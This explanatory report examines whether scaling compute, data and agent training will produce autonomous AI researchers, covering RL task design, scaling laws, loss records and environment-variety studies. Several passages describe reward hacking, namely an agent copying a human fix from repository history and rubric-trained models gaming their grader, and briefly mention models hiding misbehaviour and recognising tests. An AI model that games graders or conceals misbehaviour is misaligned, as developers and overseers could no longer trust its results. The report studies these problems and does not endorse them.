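# Will scaling compute, data and agent training produce autonomous AI researchers, or stall in narrow domains?

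## What is being scaled, and what would count as autonomous research

An autonomous AI researcher would be an AI system that carries out research, including research on AI itself, without a person directing each step. Several companies want to build one, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is aiming for March 2028. They are extending their current approach, which is to train language models with more computing power (compute), more data, and more practice tasks in which the model has to take actions as well as answer questions. Researchers disagree about whether this will produce autonomous researchers. Language models have made some of their largest gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the result, but much research can't be checked this way.

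Autonomous AI research matters because it could create a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that automating AI research and development (R&D) could bring forward both AI's benefits and its destructive uses. It could also leave fewer people able to notice errors.

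### From predicting text to finishing a task

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it taken from the public web. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its own web crawler for this, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the actual next token had probability *p*, the error, or loss, is −log *p*. A confident correct guess with *p* = 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a poor one with *p* = 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss. Scaling at this stage means using a larger model, more text and more compute. The resulting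 model can continue almost any document plausibly, including program code, but it has had no practice at carrying out tasks.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The current wave of RL started with OpenAI's o1 model, which was trained on maths and coding problems, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the startups that build training tasks for them.

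An example based on one in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* shows how an environment, a task and a grader fit together. A website has a bug that lets anyone log in by leaving the password field empty. The environment, the setting in which the model practises, contains a copy of the site's code from before the repair, an operating system to run it on, and tools for reading and editing files. The task is an instruction to fix the bug, paired with a grader. Here the grader runs unit tests, short programs that each call one piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. One test submits an empty password and checks that the site rejects it. Other tests passed before the change and must still pass afterwards, so an agent cannot succeed by blocking every login.

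A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that turns the text into action. The model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. A model working in a loop with tools is called an agent. For example, it might search for a program's login code, add a check, run the tests, read an error message and try again. The harness affects how well the agent performs, so a test score reflects both the model and its harness. In an engineering post on long coding sessions, Anthropic describes a harness with three agents (a planner, a generator and an evaluator) that built complete applications over several hours.

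Suppose the agent makes 64 attempts at the login bug and two of them pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is about 0.03. A common family of RL algorithms subtracts that average from each score, which gives +0.97 for each success and −0.03 for each failure. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reached about 70%.

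So scaling RL takes more than compute. It also takes a continuing supply of tasks at the edge of what the model can do. Companies usually pay $200 to $2,000 per task, according to Barber and Denain's sources. Mechanize, a startup in this business, estimated that training then uses about $2,400 of compute on each task, so training on a badly built one is expensive.

A bad task can reward the wrong behaviour. If the copied code still contains its later history, an agent can look up the human programmer's repair and paste it in. The tests pass, and training reinforces looking up the answer. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the task was meant to require. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A solution can also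 pass the tests without reward hacking and still be weak. One interviewee pointed out that many different repairs will satisfy the tests, and some involve better engineering decisions than others.

### What research would require

Researchers seldom get a problem that somebody else has already found, described and written a test for, as happened with the login bug. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a fuller picture of the job in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It splits the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, grouped into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

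A team might suspect that its models would learn better from text with the duplicates removed. It first has to decide whether the idea justifies using compute that other projects could use. It then designs a comparison, writes the code, builds the filtered dataset, and runs the training jobs while watching for hardware failures. Next, it analyses the results and tries to work out whether the filtering or a bug caused the difference. Finally, it reports the finding to the people who choose what goes into the next model.

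Epoch AI also rates each task on a scale of how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has adopted this scale for its own measurements and labels the steps AL0 to AL5, for "automation level".

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | Work much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
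| AL3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve |
| AL5 | The whole task, end to end | Little or nothing |

The step from AL4 to AL5 is larger than a table of the levels suggests. According to the summary of Anthropic's account in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic places about a quarter of its AI R&D at AL4 and none at AL5, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. Epoch AI calls its own ratings subjective and warns that a list drawn from human work could mislead, since AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like the work of a present-day research team.

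OpenAI distinguishes between a "research intern" and an "automated AI researcher". In autumn 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set target dates for both, as The Information reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached this goal. The automated researcher is due in March 2028. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki describes it as a system of many agents that can tackle complex problems independently, with people still "in charge and setting the goals".

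An intern works for days and an autonomous researcher for months, but the more important difference is how much people have to decide for them. An intern receives a well-defined task, so a person has already decided what to work on and done much of the design. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. An autonomous researcher would start from a much looser goal, such as "get the same performance from less data". It would have to pick a question, devise an experiment that could answer it, notice when a result was wrong, and abandon unproductive lines of work. People could still choose the aim and the budget, but if they also have to choose the experiments and catch the mistakes, the system is an intern, however long it runs.

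### Why judgement is harder to train

A task is verifiable if a program or a person can easily and reliably check whether it was done successfully. Fixing the login bug is verifiable, and so are some parts of research. CORE-Bench, for instance, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, and the model's answers are checked against the published results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates on CORE-Bench rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

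Original research has no known answers to check against, so it depends on research judgement, the ability to choose worthwhile questions, design informative experiments and tell sound results from unsound ones. Epoch AI gives the example of deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, and says it divided such tasks of "taste" especially finely because people disagree about them. Judgement takes up little of the working day. AI researchers interviewed for an earlier Epoch AI study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, said that coming up with hypotheses is quick and implementation is slow, but that both are crucial. A system that automated only implementation could therefore save most of a researcher's hours without being able to do the research itself.

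RL has trouble here because each of the 64 attempts has to be scored. A unit test gives the same result every time, within seconds. A decision to scale up a recipe can be judged only after an expensive training run, whose result also reflects everything else that changed in the meantime, and no company will repeat that run 64 times to find out which reasoning led to the better choice. Even finished work is hard to score. According to Anthropic's guide to evaluations, experts may disagree about whether a research synthesis is comprehensive, and what counts as correct depends on the purpose.

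Developers can partly remedy this by having another language model grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubric scores with checkable answers trained models better than either did alone. But a model can also learn to score well on a rubric without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions using one grading model, then had a panel of three leading models judge the results. With a weak grader, the training score rose a great deal, but the panel's scores did not rise with it. Stronger graders substantially reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Judges working without a rubric rated some answers as worse overall even though they satisfied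 a strong one. These answers covered more points but were less accurate and less relevant.

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the difficulty to the questions themselves. An open-ended question produces a vague rubric. If developers narrow the question carelessly, the rubric demands invented details that no model can verify, so every answer fails and training again yields 64 zeros. *QUBRIC* rewrites open questions as concrete scenarios with matching criteria. This makes the questions more trainable, but it also does some of the work of a researcher with good judgement, since turning a vague question into an answerable one is a large part of research.

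### Two hypotheses

The case for expecting autonomous researchers rests on transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of task the model was not trained on. According to the transfer hypothesis, a model that practises on enough different tasks learns general habits, such as planning, checking its own work and recovering from mistakes, and these carry over to open-ended research. Some evidence supports this. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that models trained across many verifiable tasks spontaneously develop strategies that look to people like reasoning. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases did so more accurately than human experts.

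Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly by showing models recorded research sessions up to just before the researcher took a wrong turn. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the researcher had 64% of the time, against 51% for a model from November 2025. Because the researcher had gone wrong in every session, the 64% figure does not show that the model is better than researchers in general, and the improvement between the two models is more informative. Anthropic cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

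The rival view, the grading-limit hypothesis, is that gains stay close to what graders can score. Models become superb at well-specified work but don't improve much in a new field until it has its own environments and graders. This view also has support. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to produce but do not transfer as well to other capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It added that the speed-up might not extend beyond well-specified tasks to "messy" ones, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

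AI could still be important and advance quickly under a grading limit. Much of AI research is measured by a number, such as pretraining loss, which agents could improve by trying thousands of variations with little judgement about any of them. This resembles one of the futures Anthropic has sketched. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, AI development in that future becomes largely automated while people still set the direction, and a company of 100 people does the work of 100,000.

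Both hypotheses predict better results on most of the popular measures, including time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. The ECI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Both measures rely largely on tasks that somebody has specified and can grade, and either hypothesis predicts progress on such tasks. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient to forecast where the automation of AI R&D is heading. The difficulty of using these measures to distinguish the two hypotheses is one reason to take that conclusion seriously.

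The predictions differ for work that is hard to grade. If skill transfers, agents should improve at this work too, perhaps with a delay, without anyone first building a grader for each new kind of problem. People should need to step in less often when agents decide what to study and analyse what they found, and AL5 should eventually appear in those phases. If grading sets the limit, automation should be concentrated in building and running experiments, and the gap between checkable and uncheckable work should widen. Progress should also be uneven across fields. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour.

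## How much of recent progress comes from larger training runs

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and several colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The paper's main plots, which the podcast CoRecursive reproduces, show loss falling along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size increase. Much of the confidence in larger training runs goes back to this result. For compute alone, a common way to write it is:

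loss = irreducible loss + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The irreducible loss would remain however much compute a company used, because, for example, no model can reliably predict which of two equally good variable names a programmer will pick. The rest is the reducible loss. *A* sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

If α = 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Another tenfold increase cuts what is left by 11%. A company that spent $10 million on its first run would need $100 million for the second and $1 billion for the third, and the third run's reducible loss would be only 21% lower than the first's. Halving it would take about a million times the compute. Even if compute grows by the same factor every year, under this formula loss falls by a little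 less each year than the year before.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, reported the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. The figures are the average loss per token (log-perplexity) on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a much newer model, which began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics, about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

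Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted log-perplexity against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line does not depend on OpenAI's unreleased internal model, which the fit leaves out, but it covers less than a year of releases.

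The factor of seven also depends a good deal on the slow period before it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out within about a year of each other, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, scored about the same, and that the decline resumed with GPT-5.3. From GPT-4 to the 0.76 model, the loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year on average. The 2026 drop could be the start of a faster trend or OpenAI catching up after a long pause.

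There are also some doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in 2023 and 2024 and made the later acceleration look sharper. The tokenizer change could not explain a fall among the 2026 models if they all share the newer tokenizer. The held-out sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model, tested on the same code with the same tokenizer, scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence against an artefact specific to OpenAI.

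OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI made "meaningful design contributions" to its latest models. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), reaches a similar view from public information in *gw's Shortform*. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. The timing is consistent with this, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, and gw estimates that five or six months separated the first of the new models from GPT-6.2. gw considers this the leading explanation but doesn't claim that it is definitely true. If it is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but the decline could continue if AI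 is increasingly finding the improvements.

The loss record alone isn't enough to determine how much of the drop came from compute, because nobody knows the irreducible loss. Suppose again that α = 0.05 and that algorithms had not improved at all. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 37 times as much compute if the irreducible loss were zero, and about 9,000 times as much if it were 0.5. OpenAI lists the unknown irreducible loss among the weaknesses of its measure, and adds that as models approach it, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

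### Loss and capability on different schedules

Pachocki published the record as part of a proposal that AI companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees problems with using it as a limit, mainly that it does not account for RL.

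IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, reports the comparison behind this objection, which sets the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

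In the table, the capability score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss stayed almost the same. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Pretraining still appears to matter, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points without the o-series' training in extended reasoning.

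Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push developers towards more RL, which risks reward hacking. He notes that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores improved as its pretrained models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). But he cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates this comparison.

Capabilities improved faster while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% in October 2024. Both changes came close to the arrival of reasoning models such as o1, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

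A further Epoch AI study, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, tested whether the acceleration was real. A curve with a bend in it can fit the data better simply by following noise, so the study compared candidate curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four capability measures tested showed an acceleration, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth, an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions.

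WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions, which may be why progress on WeirdML did not speed up. That would fit the grading-limit hypothesis, since the gains would have stopped near the kind of work developers trained for, but one benchmark is weak evidence. Epoch AI also warns that, within the same few months, companies increased RL, gave models more compute while answering, and had them produce reasoning text, so the data can't show how much each change contributed.

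In 2026 the pattern reversed, with loss breaking sharply from its trend while the ECI did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR published a possible explanation on December 5, that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. Loss measures one prediction at a time, before the model has written anything of its own, whereas capability benchmarks usually allow a long answer. A model that predicts better but makes poorer use of a long answer could therefore show a large gain on loss and an ordinary one on benchmarks.

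### From better prediction to better research

Pachocki argues for watching loss because new abilities keep appearing as it falls. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. Models with a loss below 0.8 have made what he calls transformative advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also thinks deep learning research could change as suddenly as mathematics did, because its researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, has summarised the resulting loop in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes: clever ideas lower the loss, and models with a lower loss are better at coming up with clever ideas.

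The second half of that loop is uncertain. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the gains in mathematics but not the inference that lower loss caused them. Nearly everything about the models was improving over the same period, so loss would have fallen as mathematical ability rose whether or not one caused the other. Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Without that knowledge, the 0.70 figure can be used to predict that some new ability will appear, but not that it will be research judgement.

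Another reason for caution is that loss is an average over every token in the test text, and many tokens in a codebase are closing brackets, repeated names and standard phrases. A model can lower the average by getting slightly better at predicting all of these. The decision about which experiment to run might appear in a single line of a configuration file, where it would hardly affect the average. Loss also measures how well a model predicts what programmers wrote, so a model could score very well by predicting a team's habits, including its mistaken ones.

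The comparison with mathematics is also imperfect, as Pachocki partly concedes when he writes that deep learning relies more on experimentation. A model that proposes a hundred proofs can discard the wrong ones if it can check them reliably, but testing a hundred pretraining proposals would require a training run for each.

### More capability from each operation

IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and many used far fewer. Kaplan writes that outside estimates have typically been too high and that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress here means any improvement in method that gets the same performance from less compute.

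A training run of 10²⁶ operations is only a modest step up from 2022. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed, they performed roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A model at Anthropic's 10²⁶ mark would then have used about five times as many, and with α = 0.05 that increase cuts the reducible loss by only about 8%. The 2026 Claude models are far more capable than GPT-4, and larger training runs can account for only a small part of the difference.

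Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. Sustained for three years, that would multiply the effect of each operation by about 216, which dwarfs a fivefold larger run. Other estimates are much lower:

- An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, separated scale from efficiency across 231 models. The full paper starts from a 2022 scaling law by Hoffmann and colleagues, which relates loss to model size and the amount of data, and adds terms for how efficiently newer methods use each of them. It cites a similar study in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year.
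- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs 3.7 times. Multiplied together, that is about 1.9-fold a year.
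- *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

The estimates differ partly because they hold different things fixed. The lowest leaves out improvements in data, which made up the larger part of Patel and Han's total. Their figure leaves out RL, and their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of Anthropic's 10²⁶. They also argue that better model designs helped mainly by letting companies use more compute, rather than by making training more efficient. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and communication between chips can slow training. Much of model research removed these obstacles, a benefit that would hardly show up in a small experiment. The sixfold figure may therefore be more accurate for leading models, though it's also the hardest to break down into causes.

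Patel and Han describe one way the gains could slow. If better data has driven the gains from pretraining, companies need either more text or better ways of selecting it, and the supply of text on the internet doesn't grow to meet their needs. Synthetic text, which is written by models, might make up for this. Patel and Han did not test this, and say they have no active reason to expect a stall.

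### The compute that goes into experiments

A company can still need a lot of compute when its final training runs are smaller, because finding a better method takes experiments. Testing a new filter for the training text, for example, means training at least two models. If each test uses 1% of the compute of a full training run, testing a hundred ideas uses as much as the full run, and most of the ideas will fail. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

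Small experiments help only if their results hold for large models, which they often don't. Strict filtering benefits a small model, which has little capacity to waste on bad text. Patel and Han think a large model may do better with a bigger and messier collection, because strict filtering leaves less text and the model has to train on it dozens of times. A team that trusted its small experiments could choose the wrong filter for its most expensive run. Deciding which results to check at a larger scale requires research judgement.

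On the other hand, agents are fairly well suited to improving data. According to Patel and Han, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements look like things automated researchers could simply test if they had the compute. But METR did not find that growth in compute caused the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so the pace does not depend only on how much compute is available.

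### Whether "scaling" is the right word

"Scaling", in the sense of ever larger pretraining runs, poorly describes the period between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, when the loss of OpenAI's models barely moved but their capabilities improved faster. It fits 2026 better, though OpenAI credits research as well as compute. Transformer describes arguments that the slowdown in pretraining growth was temporary, because companies ran short of chips and researchers found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The chip shortage was a real constraint, since a run of 10²⁷ operations would have taken at least 200,000 chips when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work.

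In a wider sense, companies never stopped scaling. They spent more compute on RL, longer thinking by models, and experiments, and they trained on larger and better collections of text. Each of these has its own costs and possible limits, so we can't use the smooth scaling curve from 2020 to forecast their combined effect. A forecast based only on the size of training runs would have missed the reasoning models of 2024.

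## Training agents in many different environments

If the transfer hypothesis is right, an agent that trains on enough different tasks should get better at tasks it has never practised. Researchers can test this by giving copies of one model the same amount of training, with some copies training on a wider variety of tasks, and then comparing them on tasks that none of them trained on. Several groups ran experiments like this in 2026, mostly with small open-weight models.

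### Four ways to add practice

A developer training an agent on the login bug could add practice in four ways. The agent could attempt the same bug more times, and each attempt would produce a trajectory, a record of the agent's actions and the responses to them. The developer could write more tasks for the same website, such as repairing its search box. They could add a new environment, which would be a different application with its own code, commands and error messages. Or they could keep the website and the bug but change the harness, for example by renaming the tools or deleting old messages from the agent's history.

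Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define an environment as a set of executable rules that determine which actions the agent can take, what each action changes, what the agent sees and what feedback it gets. A website with completely rewritten code is still the same environment if it responds to every action as before. They argue that more attempts and more tasks mainly make an agent competent under one set of rules, and that it needs new environments to learn to cope when the rules change. Theirs is a position paper, so evidence for this claim has to come from other work.

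Researchers draw the boundary between a harness and an environment in different places. Renaming the tools changes the agent's available actions, so it could count as a new environment under this definition, but other researchers treat it as a change of harness.

### What each kind of variety is worth

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the numbers of attempts, tasks and environments separately. They mainly used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and ran shorter versions of the experiment on an older Qwen model and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The agents worked in five domains: maths problems solved with code, software repair, websites, simulated apps, and search.

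In the maths experiments, each environment was a different version of a tool for running Python code. One version kept variables between calls, another cleared them, and a third cut off any output after 200 characters. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 versions, with the same 10,240 tasks, about two million attempts and 1,000 updates to the weights each time. An agent trained in 256 environments therefore got a thirty-second as much practice in each as an agent trained in eight. The team also varied the number of tasks from 320 to 10,240, and the number of attempts at each combination of task and environment from 1 to 32. Only the experiments that varied the number of attempts involved much more training data at each step.

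He and colleagues converted success rates into a loss, L = −log *p*, where *p* is the share of held-out tasks that the agent solved. They then fitted a formula of the same form as the pretraining scaling laws:

L − L∞ = *K* × *D*^(−α)

Here *D* is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, L∞ is the irreducible loss, and *K* and α play the same roles as *A* and α did for compute. For Qwen3-8B on maths, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B the values were 0.36, 0.23 and 0.09, from sweeps with only four points each.

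The table below shows the effect a tenfold increase would have under the Llama exponents. The last column assumes the agent starts with a 30% success rate and an L∞ of 0.10, the team's estimate for Qwen.

| Ten times more | α | Reducible loss that remains | New success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environments | 0.36 | 44% | 56% |
| Tasks | 0.23 | 59% | 47% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.09 | 81% | 37% |

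With ten times the environments, the share of failed tasks would fall from 70% to 44%, so almost two-thirds of the failures would remain. The third column does not show this error rate.

Even this is probably too optimistic, because success rates in the paper rose much less than the exponents imply. In a calibration run with Qwen3-8B, doubling the environments from 64 to 128 raised success from 28.1% to 30.4%, while an exponent of 0.41 implies about 38%. In another comparison, success was 27.8% with 16 environments and 34.5% with 256, while the formula implies about 62%. The team had chosen those 16 to cover every structural feature, which may have raised the success rate for the smaller set, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

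The paper claims only the order of the exponents, which is better supported than their exact values. Environments ranked first, tasks second and attempts last in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain. The order also held under several ways of counting distinct tasks. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement.

How much the environments differed from each other mattered a great deal. Changing only the starting content, such as the random seed, gave an exponent of just 0.07. For software repair, the team kept the compute and the number of environments fixed, at 64, and varied how many code repositories these came from. They tested the agents on repositories that had played no part in training:

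- With 64 variants of a single repository, the agent solved 18.0% of the tasks.
- With two repositories it solved 22.4%, and with four 25.2%.
- With eight repositories, and eight variants of each, it solved 26.1%.

A similar experiment with apps raised success from 28.1% to 36.5%. This is the study's best evidence for transfer, because the agent improved without extra compute and in environments that were new to it. But the first doubling of the number of repositories added 4.4 percentage points, while the third added only 0.9. The transfer was also between fairly similar tasks, from repairing some repositories to repairing others, and automatic tests graded the work in both cases.

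These experiments were tiny by industry standards. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations, and the largest allocation experiment used about 8 × 10¹⁹, roughly a millionth of that figure. Larger models showed no sign of benefiting less from variety. On maths, the exponent for environments rose from 0.38 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.43 for the 14-billion one, though the uncertainties overlap. But a frontier model has already trained in many environments, and if returns keep shrinking as they did with repositories, the next few will add little. It is reasonable to expect the ranking, but not the sizes of the gains, to carry over to frontier models.

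### Agents that depend on their harness

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents become too used to their harness, the software around them. They divided the harness into five parts: standing instructions, tools, the format of results, the handling of the agent's history, and the prescribed workflow. They wrote three versions of each part, which gave 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained agents on 18 of these, chosen so that every pairing of versions from two different parts appeared equally often, and tested them on 18 others. They also tested the trained models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, whose harness was not one of the 243.

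They compared this with training in a single harness, using GRPO, a common RL algorithm. Across three benchmarks, in unseen harnesses and in Claude Code, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 29.8% after training in one harness and 39.0% after training in 18. A 30-billion-weight model averaged 37.3% and 42.8%. With a second algorithm, PPO, the two models gained 3.0 and 5.6 points.

On one benchmark, some of the larger model's apparent skill after training in a single harness was familiarity with that harness. In the original harness, the model scored almost the same after either kind of training, 59.8% and 59.6%. In unseen harnesses, the version trained in one harness dropped to 48.1%, while the version trained in 18 scored 58.6%.

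Training in only one harness could make a model worse. On a benchmark of professional office work, the small model solved 6.8% of tasks in Claude Code before this training and 5.8% after it. Training in 18 harnesses instead raised the score to 14.8%. But with the same training budget, agents trained in all 243 harnesses did worse than agents trained in the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the harnesses used in the test.

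### Why training levels off

Agents often stop improving during RL while still failing many of their training tasks. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to tasks that are too easy or too hard to learn from, and to training that repeats a narrow set of patterns.

Their system turned programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments, each of which can generate an unlimited number of puzzles of adjustable difficulty. A sorting puzzle, for example, gets harder as the list gets longer. The system makes the next puzzles harder when the agent succeeds more often than a target rate and easier when it succeeds less often. If an environment's difficulty hasn't risen for ten training steps, the system replaces that environment with another and may bring it back later.

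Xu and colleagues compared SCALER with RL on two fixed collections of maths problems. The agents trained on the fixed collections levelled off, while the SCALER agent was still improving after 1,000 steps. A 4-billion-weight model averaged 35.9% across five benchmarks before any RL. It reached 54.3% with SCALER, against 52.0% and 51.1% with the fixed collections, so SCALER's advantage was modest.

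The model trained with SCALER scored slightly lower on a standard set of maths problems than the models trained on the fixed collections, but higher on a difficult test of general reasoning (14.6%, against 10.0% and 12.8%). Practice on programming puzzles therefore seems to have improved other kinds of reasoning. However, all the puzzles had a single correct answer that a program could check, and the test questions also had known answers.

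Training can also level off because of the algorithm. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in physics simulations rather than language models. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the agent. Each batch is only a sample, so the update computed from it is partly noise. If the updates are too large, the agent keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it.

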